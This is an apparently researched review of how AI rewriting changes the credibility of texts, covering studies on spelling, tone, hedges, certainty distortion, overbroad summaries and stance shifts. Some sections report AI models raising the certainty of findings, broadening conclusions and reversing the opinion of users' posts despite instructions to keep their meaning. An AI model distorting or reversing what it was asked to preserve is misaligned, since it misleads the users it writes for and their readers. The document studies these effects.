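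A second experiment, with 250 people and 20 pairs of summaries instead of five, found smaller differences. The AI versions scored 4.81 for credibility and the human ones 4.73. For trustworthiness, the scores were 4.71 and 4.64. Either gap could be due to chance. Markowitz had chosen the pairs that differed most in their use of common words, so using 20 meant including pairs with less contrast, though still more than a typical pair would have. This may explain the weaker result.

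Both experiments probably overstate how much ordinary readers rely on simplicity. The first experiment's instructions, which the second largely repeated, told participants to base their judgements on how the summary was written. The AI and human summaries could also differ in what they included, so the wording may not explain the whole difference. Participants rated the scientists, not the truth of the findings.

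In both experiments, people thought the scientists behind the AI summaries were slightly less intelligent, by about 0.15 points, even though simple wording improved some other impressions. In an older experiment by Oppenheimer, listed by Okuhara and colleagues, complex wording instead led to worse ratings of essays and their authors. Difficult writing may seem clever when it is about a difficult subject but pretentious in an ordinary essay.

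The AI summaries also helped people understand the research. In the second experiment, participants described each study in their own words, and two AI models scored the descriptions for accuracy. Scores averaged 0.92 after an AI summary and 0.72 after a human one. People who understand a finding better may have good reason to trust it more, so it isn't necessarily a mistake to believe a finding more after it has been simplified.

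### Concrete wording

Small changes of wording may make a statement seem truer. In 2010, Hansen and Wänke reported that people were more likely to believe trivia statements written in concrete language than statements with the same meaning written in abstract language. The difference is roughly that between "people in Turkey drink a lot of tea" and "Turkey is a tea-drinking nation", though neither wording provides more evidence than the other.

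Henderson, Vallée-Tourangeau and Simons, with help from Hansen, tried to replicate the finding in a 2019 registered report, a format in which a journal reviews the study plan before the results are known. Henderson's thesis, *Dispelling illusions of truth* (2021), reports that neither of their two experiments found an effect larger than the smallest one they considered meaningful. Henderson concludes that there is considerable cause to doubt that the effect exists, and reason for scepticism about other subtle cues to truth. The thesis found much stronger evidence that repetition affects belief, although this effect shrank as the delay between repetitions grew from minutes to a month.

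### Predicted effects of a rewrite

None of these experiments measured how much more people believe a forum post after a model has paraphrased it, so the estimates below are predictions. They are all on a scale from 0 to 100 so that they can be compared.

Toning down heavy enthusiasm should raise credibility the most, by about ten points. Simplifying dense scientific prose should raise the author's credibility and trustworthiness by one to five points, with one more likely for ordinary texts. Removing insults and swearing should make a writer seem much more competent but increase belief in the claim by only one or two points. Making the wording more concrete should have little or no effect. The effect of deleting hedges is hard to predict because deleting them changes the claim as well as the style.

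The beetroot post is already easy to read, so a model can't make it much more credible by simplifying it. Most of the benefit should come from correct spelling, ordinary capitalisation and a calmer tone. Based on Witchel's experiments, correcting the spelling and capitalisation would raise trust by about 14 points. A calmer tone might bring the total to nearly 25, if its effect adds to the others and is as large as the one König and Jucks found for enthusiasm. If the rewrite doesn't change the claim, belief that beetroot can replace blood pressure tablets would probably rise much less, perhaps only a few points.

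## Do these cues identify unreliable sources?

When a model removes a warning sign, readers lose useful information only if the sign helped identify unreliable sources. The experiments by Witchel and colleagues could not test whether misspellings and capitals do this, so the evidence has to come from studies that compare the style of true and false texts.

### An invented example

Suppose that 30% of the posts on a forum are false, and that 40% of the false posts and 10% of the true ones contain words in all capitals. For 1,000 posts, these rates give the following counts.

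| Posts | False | True | Chance that a post is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| With capitals | 120 | 70 | 63% |
| Without capitals | 180 | 630 | 22% |
| All posts, after rewriting | 300 | 700 | 30% |

Bayes' rule gives the same answer for a post with capitals:

P(false | capitals) = (0.4 × 0.3) / (0.4 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7) = 0.63

If a model rewrites every post in tidy prose, one possible harm is that readers lose information. Before the rewrite, they could use capitals to separate riskier posts from safer ones. Afterward, even a reader who knows exactly what the model did can only give every post the same 30% chance of being false.

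The other harm is that readers may trust an outdated figure. A reader who has learned that posts without capitals are false 22% of the time may apply that figure to all 1,000 rewritten posts and expect 222 false ones, but there are 300. The figure is still right for the 810 posts that never had capitals, so the whole error comes from the other 190, of which 63% are false.

Suppose a cautious reader follows advice only if its chance of being false is below 25%. Before the rewriting, this reader follows 810 posts, 180 of them false. If they trust posts just as much after the rewriting, they follow all 1,000, 300 of them false. If they learn that the chance is now 30%, they follow none, which avoids every false post but also misses 700 true ones. Experience can therefore correct the reader's trust without restoring the information they used to tell posts apart.

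If words in all capitals appeared in 10% of true posts and 10% of false posts, removing them would not make it harder to tell the two apart. It would even help readers who had wrongly treated capitals as a sign that a post was false.

### The style of fake news

Fake news headlines contain more words in all capitals than real news headlines. Horne and Adalı (2017), in *This Just In*, compared 36 real and 35 fake stories that had done well on Facebook before the 2016 US election, then 75 real and 75 fake political stories they collected themselves. In both sets, the fake headlines were also longer and contained more names. One began "BREAKING BOMBSHELL: NYPD Blows Whistle on New Hillary Emails". The fake articles themselves were shorter than the real ones, with fewer quotations and fewer technical words. Swearing did not distinguish real from fake stories in the second set, although it was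 more common in satire.

Horne and Adalı then trained a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to sort texts into groups. It correctly sorted 78% of the second set using four features of the headline, and 71% using four features of the article's body. Guessing would get 50%. Neither version used capitals as a feature. The paper's figures also show that fake articles used a greater variety of words for their length, although its text describes them as repetitive.

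These results may reflect differences between outlets more than differences between true and false stories. Horne and Adalı took the fake stories in their second set from websites known for fake news and the real ones from respected outlets such as the BBC. Potthast, Kiesel and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *A Stylometric Inquiry into Hyperpartisan and Fake News* that a classifier could score well by learning the house style of a few websites.

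Potthast and colleagues used 1,627 articles from nine publishers, three mainstream and six hyperpartisan (extremely one-sided). BuzzFeed journalists had fact-checked each article. The researchers counted an article as fake if it was mostly false or a mixture of true and false, and they always tested the classifier on publishers left out of its training data.

They reported the results as F1 scores, which combine two measures. Precision is the share of flagged articles that really belong to the target group, and recall is the share of the target group that the classifier flags. The formula is:

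F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The classifier identified hyperpartisan articles with a precision of 0.69 and a recall of 0.89. Its F1 score, which is high only when both measures are high, was 0.78. Flagging every article as hyperpartisan would have scored 0.66.

The classifier did much worse at finding fake news. This test covered only the hyperpartisan publishers, because the mainstream ones had published almost nothing false. Of the articles that the best style-based version flagged, 43% were fake (its precision), compared with 39% of all the articles in the test. It found 49% of the fake articles (its recall), for an F1 of 0.46. Calling every article fake would have scored 0.56, but F1 rewards indiscriminate flagging when the target group is large, so precision is more informative here. Capitals in the invented example were far more useful, raising the chance of falsehood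 from 30% to 63%.

Style is still useful to someone who reads all nine publishers. Among articles with factual content, about 39% of the hyperpartisan ones were fake, compared with only 1% of the mainstream ones. Style helps identify the kind of publisher, which predicts falsehood. If the classifier flagged fake articles as often as other hyperpartisan ones, about 27% of the articles it called hyperpartisan would be fake, compared with about 6% of the rest. So a reader who can't see the original style loses a useful hint about where these articles came from, but learns that and more from the publisher's name.

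Unreliable outlets also choose different stories, so a difference in topic can look like a difference in style. Saldanha, Garimella and Volkova (2020) tried to remove this difference in *Understanding and Explicitly Measuring Linguistic and Stylistic Properties of Deception* by matching 105,365 pairs of tweets about the same events, one from a credible source and one from a deceptive source. They trained a model to translate between the two styles, then compared real credible tweets with the model's deceptive versions.

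The deceptive versions were slightly shorter, at 68 characters instead of 74, and about 0.8 of a school grade harder to read. Mildly positive words made up 3.3% of the deceptive text and 2.6% of the credible text. Some results reversed earlier findings. With topic held constant, credible tweets contained more assertive verbs, such as "claim", and more reporting verbs, such as "admit". Most of these gaps are too small for a person to notice in a single tweet, and some may be quirks of the translation model.

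Neither Horne and Adalı nor Potthast and colleagues counted misspellings, the cue with the best evidence of lowering trust. Their classifiers also measured things readers don't consciously track, such as how often three-letter sequences occur. All of this research is about news, so it can't show how often capitals accompany bad advice on a health forum.

### Fraudulent science

Scientific papers are a harder test because journals require much the same style from everyone. In 2015, David Markowitz and Jeffrey Hancock compared 253 papers retracted for fraudulent data with 253 unretracted papers, matched where possible by year, journal and subject. The fraudulent papers contained more jargon and were harder to read, but a classifier using five such features was right only 57.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

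Braud and Søgaard (2017), in *Is writing style predictive of scientific fraud?*, reanalysed the same papers using other features. Classification was 54.1% accurate using hedges, 52.2% using pronouns, and between 53% and 54% using logical relations between sentences, such as contrast and cause. A reader would therefore learn almost nothing by counting hedges. The two groups did use slightly different hedges, with "conceivably" more common in the fraudulent papers and "occasionally" more common in the honest ones.

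A classifier that counted the words and short grammatical patterns in each paper did much better, with an accuracy of 76%. Braud and Søgaard found that many technical terms were strongly associated with fraud, and suspected that the classifier had learned patterns specific to this collection. It may have learned which topics had fraudulent papers between 1973 and 2013 and, if the collection included several papers by the same person, that person's habits. Neither would help a reader judge a new paper on another subject.

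Even 76% accuracy would be of limited use in practice, because fraud is much rarer among published papers than in a collection where half the papers are fraudulent. If one paper in 100 were fraudulent and a classifier were right 76% of the time about both fraudulent and genuine papers, only about 3% of the papers it flagged would be fraudulent. At 57.2% accuracy, 1.3% of them would be, barely above the 1% for papers chosen at random.

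### How well people tell true news from false

Human readers can use their knowledge of the world as well as style. The high average discernment that Pfänder and Altay found was widespread, not limited to a few experts. In the 22 articles for which they had individual ratings, covering 42,074 people, about 80% of participants rated true news higher than false news overall.

Most of this ability doesn't seem to depend on how a page looks. Discernment was about the same whether studies showed only a headline or added a picture, and it wasn't reliably different when they showed the source. These comparisons are between different studies, so other differences between them may have hidden an effect.

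Pfänder and Altay suggest that people notice typical features of false news, which tends to be more sensational, surprising and politically slanted than true news. A paraphrase can remove a sensational tone, but a surprising claim is still surprising in neutral prose. Readers should therefore keep some of their ability to tell true news from false after rewriting, although these studies don't show how much.

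People's accounts of their own judgements also suggest that they rely on content. In *A Survey on the Criteria Used to Judge (Fake) News*, 88.4% of 329 Italians said that unusual and superfluous details made them judge a story fake. Only 40.4% mentioned the reliability of the source, and 35.9% said they looked for confirmation elsewhere. Like the comments about websites that Fogg collected, these answers are weak evidence of what caused the judgements.

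The overall figure probably overstates how well readers tell true stories from false ones. Most studies took their false stories from fact-checking sites, which tend to pick conspicuous falsehoods. Three papers instead used headlines collected automatically as news outlets published them, which 10,170 Americans rated soon afterwards. Discernment was lower, and people were more inclined to believe false stories than to doubt true ones. Readers who can spot a famous hoax may do much worse with today's news, because they have less background knowledge and more reason to rely on style.

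### Websites that look trustworthy

Surface cues can mislead even highly educated readers. In *Lateral Reading*, Wineburg and McGrew (2017) watched 10 professional fact-checkers, 10 historians and 25 Stanford undergraduates think aloud as they judged live websites. One task asked participants to compare articles about bullying from two medical organisations. The American Academy of Pediatrics, with 64,000 members, is the world's largest professional body for paediatricians. The American College of Pediatricians, with perhaps 200 to 500 members, broke away from it in 2002 over adoption by same-sex couples.

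All 10 fact-checkers judged the Academy's site more reliable. Half of the historians would not choose between the two sites, and 60% of the students preferred the College's. One student trusted the College because of "how official it looks", including its font and logo. Others liked its headings and bullet points, or its lack of advertisements. Seven historians commented on the article's references, which made it look scholarly, although two of the ten references led to Yahoo News blogs and one to an online dictionary.

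The fact-checkers hardly read the College's page. On average they left it after 32 seconds to search for information about the organisation. Wineburg and McGrew call this method lateral reading because it means opening new browser tabs alongside the original page. The historians who left took 88 seconds and the students who left took 100, while two historians and nine students never left.

In another task, participants had five minutes to assess an article against raising the minimum wage. The website looked like the work of a neutral research institute, but a public relations firm that lobbied for restaurants and hotels had created both the website and the institute. Participants who had not found the institute after five minutes got a hint and extra time. Even so, only six of the historians and 40% of the students discovered the firm, compared with all of the fact-checkers.

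The study was small, and the researchers chose websites whose appearance concealed who was behind them. The results show that a professional look can deceive careful readers, but not how often professional-looking sites are unreliable. The fact-checkers also had more experience, since they did this kind of work for a living. Other people can learn some of their methods, however. According to *Lateral reading* (2021), which tested an online course for college students, earlier in-person lessons had improved how school and college students judged online sources.

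Lateral reading requires a name to search for. If an AI model drops the College's logo, font and layout but writes "according to the American College of Pediatricians", a reader can still look the group up, and may be less impressed by it than the students were. If the model writes only "according to paediatricians", it also removes the misleading design, but the reader can't tell which group to look up.

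### False alarms against honest writers

In the invented example, 70 of the 190 posts in capitals are true, so a reader who dismisses them all is wrong about more than a third. Judging posts by such cues does more harm to people whose errors have nothing to do with how careful they are about facts. Suppose that writers with dyslexia or little schooling misspell a word in 80% of their posts, whether true or false. Their misspellings are then unrelated to whether a post is true, but a reader who relies on the general rule will doubt most of their posts. Removing these writers' misspellings could make readers' judgements more accurate, which is part of the ethical case for smoothing.

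People writing in a second language may face a similar penalty. In *Preliminary evidence of linguistic bias in academic reviewing* (2020), Politzer-Ahles, Girolamo and Spychalska asked researchers to rate the scientific quality of abstracts that had the same content but either followed or departed from the conventions of academic English. The researchers tended to rate the unconventional versions lower, though this evidence is only suggestive.

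Research on speech has produced conflicting results. In *Why don't we believe non-native speakers?* (2010), Lev-Ari and Keysar reported that Americans found trivia statements less true when they heard them in a foreign accent. The speakers were only reading statements the researchers had given them, so their own knowledge should not have mattered. Lev-Ari and Keysar attributed the effect to processing fluency, since an accent makes speech harder to follow.

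In *Foreign Accent Does Not Influence Cognitive Judgments* (2013), Souza and Markman could not reproduce the result. Stocker also found no effect in Switzerland in 2017. But in 2021, Boduch-Grabka and Lev-Ari found that British listeners were less inclined to believe statements in a Polish accent, and that the bias shrank after the listeners had spent some time hearing the accent. The effect may therefore depend on the accent and on how familiar listeners are with it. It may not carry over to writing, where a reader can reread a difficult sentence.

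Dialect is a separate matter, because listeners may understand it well and still look down on it. Frances, Costa and Baus (2018) found no difference in credibility between statements in listeners' own accent and statements in the accent of another country that shares their language. But this doesn't show how readers treat a written dialect that many people associate with poverty or poor schooling. The spelling experiments are more relevant here, because readers who don't know the dialect can mistake its nonstandard spellings for errors.

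False alarms can also affect a whole genre. Lai (2026), in *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?*, had four AI models judge news articles from their text alone. Two models wrongly labeled true celebrity stories fake more often than true hard news, by 10.1 and 8.8 percentage points, while the other two showed no comparable gap. Rewriting the celebrity stories in a hard-news style made little consistent difference. The false alarms seem to have depended on subject matter at least as much as tone, so a writer can't always avoid them by changing style.

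### Scam emails

Crude style may be most informative when the writer has a reason to keep it. Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, asked in *Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They Are from Nigeria?* (2012) why fraudsters tell a story that many people recognise as a scam. Sending emails costs almost nothing, but corresponding with the people who reply takes time, and most of them become suspicious before they pay. An absurd email puts off everyone except the most gullible, so the scammer spends less time on people who won't pay.

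Herley's argument is mathematical, and its core is simple:

profit = (victims × gain from each) − (fruitless replies × cost of each)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a plausible email brings 2,000 replies, 40 of them from people who will pay $1,000. If each fruitless exchange costs $30 of the scammer's time, the scammer loses $18,800. If an absurd email brings only 100 replies, 30 of them from people who will pay, the scammer makes a profit of $27,900.

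This explains how crudeness could help scammers, but it doesn't prove that they are crude on purpose. Herley was writing about the outlandish story and the mention of Nigeria, and others have extended the idea to bad spelling. Some scammers may write poor English because they don't know it well. Either way, the crude style is a useful warning to the recipient, and a model removes it by summarising the email as "a lawyer writes about an unclaimed inheritance".

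The incentive to write crudely also depends on the cost of answering replies. If an AI model answers them and each fruitless exchange costs $1 instead of $30, the plausible email earns $38,040 and the absurd one earns $29,930. A scammer who had been writing crudely on purpose would then earn more by writing well.

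## What does AI rewriting change in a text?

A one-line summary of a scam email removes all of its crude style. Ordinary rewriting removes less of it, and researchers have measured the effect on some style cues much better than on others. They have also found changes beyond style, in how certain a text sounds, how broadly it states its findings and even which side it takes.

### Spelling mistakes and capitals

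The claim that AI rewriting removes misspellings and capitals is mostly an assumption. Studies usually count kinds of words or compare meanings, and rarely report how many errors survive. The assumption is safe, since people often use these tools to correct errors, and models may even be bad at preserving them. Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025) note in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* that models cannot convincingly imitate an illiterate person, because their training data contain too little writing of that kind.

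### Emotional words and personal voice

AI rewriting quickly removes rudeness. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) had six models pass texts along chains of 50 rewrites, and used a classifier to score each version for rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language. The scores soon fell almost to zero. The texts' positive or negative tone changed much less, at least when the models were asked only to rephrase.

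Other emotional words can become more common. Abdulhai and colleagues had three models revise 86 essays about self-driving cars that university students had written in 2021. The models used an expert's feedback, as the students had when revising their own essays. In their general revisions, the models increased positive words by 37–54% and negative words by 24–38%, while the students typically changed each category by less than 5%.

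These figures come from a fixed list of words with emotional associations, so they measure tone imperfectly. The models also added adjectives and cut pronouns, and a more descriptive text tends to contain more words from the list even if it sounds no more heated. AI rewriting reliably removes insults but may leave enthusiasm or worry in place, so the rewritten prose is not necessarily emotionally neutral.

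The loss of personal voice is better established. Even when Abdulhai and colleagues asked for minimal edits, the models cut pronouns by 31–56%. Those include words such as "it" and "they", but van Nuenen found a similar decline in first-person pronouns.

### Hedges and attribution

Hedges have become rarer in machine-learning abstracts since language models came into wide use. *SciZoom* (2026) found that words such as "may" and "suggest" fell from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words, with no matching rise in assertive language. This is consistent with models removing hedges, but the earlier and later abstracts come from different papers, so the topics or the authors' habits may also have changed.

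In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing each text with its own rewrite. They define a certainty difference:

certainty difference = certainty of the rewrite − certainty of the original

A positive difference means that the rewrite sounds surer than the original. Certainty distortion is the share of texts for which the difference isn't zero. If 30 of 100 rewrites sound surer than their originals, 20 sound less sure and 50 sound the same, certainty distortion is 50%.

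The researchers used 397 one-sentence findings from scientific papers and 800 sentences from radiology reports. They chose half of the radiology sentences for containing an epistemic marker. Five models paraphrased every sentence. In two style-directed tasks, the models also rewrote the scientific findings as if for *The New York Times* and the radiology sentences in simple language for patients. The table shows certainty distortion for each task.

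| Model | Science, paraphrased | Science, as news | Radiology, paraphrased | Radiology, simplified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5% | 44.3% | 25.8% | 12.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1% | 74.8% | 29.1% | 20.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2% | 75.3% | 24.3% | 26.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1% | 57.7% | 31.1% | 18.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0% | 69.3% | 38.3% | 26.0% |

The researchers compared texts in pairs rather than scoring each one separately, because certainty has no natural unit. They had another model, GPT-5.4 mini, judge which of two texts stated the main finding with more certainty, then repeated the comparison with the order reversed and counted contradictory answers as ties.

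To check this method, they had 129 people compare 240 pairs of texts. The participants agreed only weakly with one another (Krippendorff's alpha was about 0.25, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The model matched the average human verdict better than a typical participant did, with a correlation of 0.47 compared with 0.34. It is therefore a reasonable substitute for a human judge, but readers will often disagree about whether a particular rewrite sounds surer. The distortion measure counts a slight change the same as a large one, so 75% distortion doesn't mean that 75% of the rewrites would seriously mislead anyone.

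Most of the models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. On scientific findings, GPT-5.4 nano and Llama 3.3 raised and lowered it about equally often. On radiology sentences, Llama lowered certainty more often than it raised it, while GPT-5.4 nano raised it three times as often as it lowered it. Tentative sentences have more room to become more certain, but this doesn't fully explain the imbalance, because on scientific findings four of the five models raised the certainty of 50–75% of the most tentative sentences and lowered the certainty of only 20–50% of the most confident ones.

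The rewrites also changed attribution, although the evidence for this comes from reading examples rather than from a count. In news rewrites, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite adopted phrases such as "scientists have" and verbs such as "discovered", while GPT-5.4 nano mostly kept wording like "we find". "Scientists have discovered" still attributes the claim, but to scientists in general rather than to one team, and "discovered" implies that the finding is true.

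Larger models did not consistently distort less. In news rewriting, distortion was 74.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 55.7% for the larger Claude Opus 4.7, but the full GPT-5.4, at 46.1%, did slightly worse than GPT-5.4 nano. The full GPT-5.4 raised certainty in 15% of its news rewrites and lowered it in 31%, so not every model exaggerates more often than it understates.

Human writers also distort certainty. Earlier research suggests that the media inflate around 30% of scientific findings. On average, the five models raised certainty in 39.7% of their news rewrites, but the comparison is loose because the earlier studies used different texts and measures. For a closer comparison, Belem and colleagues applied their own method to real news sentences about the same 397 findings. Certainty differed from the original in 23.9% of those sentences, compared with 44.3–75.3% for the models. Even this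 isn't a controlled test, because the journalists had their own editorial aims and may have used other information, such as an interview with the scientist.

The researchers reduced distortion from 50.6% to 40.1% in paraphrases and from 64.3% to 41.9% in news rewrites by telling the models to preserve the meaning, add nothing unsupported and keep the original level of certainty. In paraphrases, rises in certainty became about as common as falls. These errors roughly cancel out across many texts, but someone who reads only one can still be misled about how certain the original was.

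The same tendency appears in longer texts. When models rewrote or summarised whole academic abstracts, they changed the certainty of only 15–25% of the claims that the researchers could match to the original, but they raised it 3 to 11 times as often as they lowered it. The researchers had not checked this version of their method against human judgements.

A rewrite can also drop a hedge and change the argument at the same time. One student in Abdulhai's collection wrote that the perks of self-driving cars don't outweigh the cons, so "perhaps America is not ready" for them. Claude Haiku, asked for a grammar edit, deleted "perhaps" and wrote that the drawbacks don't outweigh the benefits. The edit made the conclusion firmer but reversed the reason for it. The prompts in this experiment generally included the expert's feedback, which may have encouraged changes beyond grammar but doesn't justify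 reversing the comparison.

### Broader claims in summaries

A summary can overstate a finding even when the original has no hedge to remove. "Beetroot juice lowered blood pressure in 40 of the 60 patients" might become "beetroot juice lowers blood pressure", or even "patients should drink beetroot juice". Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, looked for three such changes: dropping a quantity, changing a result from past to present tense, and turning a description into a recommendation.

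They compared 4,900 summaries by 10 models with the original abstracts and articles. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B did worst. Their summaries contained broad conclusions more often than the originals did, by 26 to 73 percentage points depending on the texts and the prompt. Claude models did best, and their summaries of abstracts were not reliably broader than the originals.

Asking ChatGPT-4o for accuracy led it to draw broad conclusions more often when summarizing 100 medical abstracts. Of the original abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion. So did 65 of the summaries when the prompt only requested a summary, and 80 when it also told the model to avoid inaccuracies. Belem's instructions were more successful, perhaps because they named the property that the model should preserve.

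The two studies also had different results for temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is. Peters and Chin-Yee found that the odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower at a temperature of zero than at 0.7, and suggested using lower temperatures. Belem and colleagues found more certainty distortion at zero than at their usual setting. Lowering the temperature may therefore reduce broad conclusions but increase certainty distortion.

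For full articles, the researchers compared the AI summaries with expert summaries from *NEJM Journal Watch*, which digests medical research for doctors. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the AI summaries. That figure covers only models from OpenAI and DeepSeek, all now old. The researchers didn't judge whether the broader claims were justified. Summaries normally use the present tense, and a well-supported result may justify it.

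One possible reason models write broader summaries is that they rate broad claims as more credible than people do. *Generics in science communication* (2026) found that models rated scientific conclusions and unquantified generalisations more highly than laypeople or experts did. ChatGPT-5 also preferred such generalisations for reporting science, whereas human participants disliked them. Nobody has yet shown that these ratings cause the broader summaries.

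### Political statements

Rewriting can also change the opinion a text expresses. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, had nine models improve Twitter posts on contested topics and turn one-sentence arguments into posts. The models had instructions to keep the user's voice and meaning. Classifiers then scored each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour).

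The table shows how often a rewrite took the opposite side from its original, for a small open model and for the one proprietary model in the study. The posts about feminism and atheism were improved versions of Twitter posts, and the others were drafts based on arguments.

| Topic and change | Gemma 3 12B | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Feminism: against to in favour | 60.8% | 18.8% |
| Feminism: in favour to against | 0.4% | 0.9% |
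| Gun control: against to in favour | 31.6% | 20.8% |
| Gun control: in favour to against | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| Death penalty: against to in favour | 0.3% | 1.6% |
| Death penalty: in favour to against | 21.8% | 11.2% |
| Atheism: against to in favour | 1.3% | 3.6% |
| Atheism: in favour to against | 19.3% | 1.5% |

The changes were too one-sided to be random errors. Rewrites that stayed on the same side also tended to shift in a consistent direction, and models from different companies mostly shifted the same way.

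However, the classifiers may exaggerate the number of reversals. They correctly labelled only 82% of the human posts on feminism. The researchers used posts that the classifiers had labelled correctly, but the classifiers could still have mislabelled the rewrites. If many of the posts against feminism were crude or sarcastic, classifiers trained on them might label a polite version as favourable, so some apparent changes of opinion could be changes of style. The method must detect opinion to some extent, because the models' lean in favour of abortion weakened, and sometimes reversed, when the researchers gave the models more conservative instructions.

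Small shifts could add up if many people use the same model. In a simulation based on the structure of a real Twitter network, the average opinion on abortion moved by up to 8.9 times the shift from a single round of AI rewriting. This happened because the simulated users repeatedly adjusted their views towards the rewritten posts they read, then passed on their adjusted views. The size of the effect depends on how stubborn the researchers assumed people to be, and the simulation did not test whether real people would change their minds.

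### Repeated rewriting

Online text may pass through several models, for example when one summarises an article that another has polished. Perez and colleagues described the long-run effect with a straight line:

score after 50 rewrites = a + s × original score

If s is close to zero, texts end up with nearly the same score wherever they start. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a is 0.02 and s is 0.1 for rudeness. A text that starts at 0.80 falls to 0.10 after 50 rewrites and to 0.03 after another 50. Rudeness showed a stronger pull towards a single value than the other three properties the researchers tracked, which were positivity, difficulty and length. The pull was also weaker when models had to rephrase a text than when they could continue it or take inspiration from it.

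The effect of a single rewrite can be a poor predictor of the effect of many. In these experiments, a text's difficulty changed little after one step but dramatically along the chain. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) found that distortion also built up when models repeatedly translated texts between languages, often more so in longer and more complex chains. The models in Perez's study are several generations old, so its exact figures may no longer apply.

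Repeated AI paraphrasing changes certainty more in some fields than in others. When Belem and colleagues had models paraphrase their own output five times, most of the distortion in scientific findings appeared at the first step, but distortion in radiology sentences kept growing. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of the radiology sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five. The share that became less certain stayed roughly level for every model. The radiology sentences contained about three times as many epistemic markers per 100 words, so the models may have had more to remove.

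### The usual style of AI prose

Rewriting also gives a text new features. In *Large language models reshape the language of science*, Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had models polish 1,000 abstracts that Chinese researchers had written in 2020. The words became longer and the share of nouns, verbs and adjectives rose, while the sentence structure became simpler. This pattern held across several models and prompts. It also appeared in 21.36 million published abstracts, where it became much stronger in 2024. Markowitz got simpler wording from GPT-4 by asking for summaries for non-specialists, so a model can write plainly when the instructions call for it.

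Milička and colleagues found a similar shift across many kinds of writing. They gave 16 models the first 500 words of British texts, told the instruction-following ones to continue in the same style, and compared the results with what the human authors had written next. Most models' continuations were less "involved" (informal and interactive) and more "informational" than the human ones, though some matched the original style closely. Continuing a text differs from rewriting it, but the result suggests that many models drift towards an informational register even when they have a sample to imitate.

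As texts move towards one style, they become harder to tell apart. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) found that rewriting kept the core content but reduced the variance in writing complexity by 21–50%. Variance is a squared measure, so the typical gap between texts shrank by only about 11–29%. Much of the difference in complexity therefore remains after rewriting, although this measure doesn't cover cues such as capitals and misspellings.

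There is little evidence about the newest models. *Verbal Tics in Frontier Language Models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed research and public discussion up to October 2026, when the current models included GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. It found few comparable measurements of style for the latest releases. Some users reported clearer prose, while others reported the same habits. GPT-5.6 Luna reversed fewer opinions than most of the models that Tsirtsis and colleagues tested, so newer systems may preserve meaning better. But Luna seemed to reverse nearly one in five of the posts against feminism, even when explicitly told to keep their meaning.

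## Do readers believe falsehoods more after AI has rewritten them?

Readers probably believe more falsehoods after a model has rewritten them in a calm, serious tone, but the main evidence is one small study. In that study, plain paraphrasing had little effect. Most other experiments compare AI text with human text that made different claims, so their results may depend on what the texts claimed as well as how they were written.

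### Chen and Shu's test

The closest test is in *Can LLM-Generated Misinformation Be Detected?*, for which Canyu Chen and Kai Shu had ChatGPT (then running GPT-3.5) rewrite false political news stories. Ten people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, labelled each item "factual" or "nonfactual" from their own impressions. They spotted 40.7% of the human-written false stories, 38.4% of the plain paraphrases and 24.2% of the rewrites that ChatGPT had been told to make serious, calm and informative.

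Plain paraphrasing lowered the success rate by only 2.3 percentage points. Four of the ten evaluators did better on the paraphrases than on the originals, and a paired test on the ten published scores gives p = 0.24, so chance could easily explain the difference. The style-directed rewrites lowered the rate by 16.5 points, and nine of the ten evaluators did worse on them (p ≈ 0.0001).

Both kinds of rewrite put the stories into the model's own words, so rewording alone can't explain the larger drop. The style the model is asked to use seems to matter much more. A plain paraphrase may leave a sensational tone in place, since Perez and colleagues found that a text's positive or negative tone changed little when models only rephrased it. Published news stories also tend to contain fewer spelling mistakes than forum posts, so a paraphrase would have fewer errors to correct. A plain paraphrase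 may therefore have a larger effect on the beetroot post than the small one found here.

The instructions for the calm version also called for a more convincing story, so the model may have improved the argument as well as the tone. To check that the rewrites kept the original content, Chen and Shu read examples and compared embeddings, which represent a text's meaning as a list of numbers. The embeddings of the originals and rewrites mostly overlapped, but removing a "may" would barely change a text's embedding.

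The evaluators judged different stories in each form, 100 originals and 50 of each kind of rewrite, so the rewritten stories may have been harder to spot even before rewriting. This could easily produce a gap of 2.3 points but probably not one of 16.5. In the worst case for this kind of error, where all ten evaluators agreed about every story, the standard error of the larger gap would be about 7.8 points.

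A more serious problem is that each person judged roughly 650 items, and all of them were false. We therefore can't tell whether the calm rewrites made people worse at telling true stories from false ones or made them more likely to believe any story, true or false.

No larger study seems to have repeated this comparison of originals, plain paraphrases and calm rewrites. GPT-3.5 is also several generations old, and newer models may be better at following instructions about tone or preserving the content.

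### Newer tests of the same text before and after

Joos, Bouleimen and colleagues (2026), in *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts*, found no overall effect of AI rewriting on trust. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the small open model Gemma 3 4B rewrote six LinkedIn posts from before 2020, each under four sets of instructions. Each of the 214 participants rated one original post and rewrites of three others. The researchers had predicted that the rewrites would seem more trustworthy, but the estimated difference was close to zero. Participants identified which posts AI had altered with 49% accuracy, no better than chance.

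More detailed instructions raised readers' trust. Trust rose most when the instructions also asked the model to add an idea missing from the original, even though this meant the model invented part of the content. As in Chen and Shu's study, different kinds of AI rewriting had different effects, which the average does not show.

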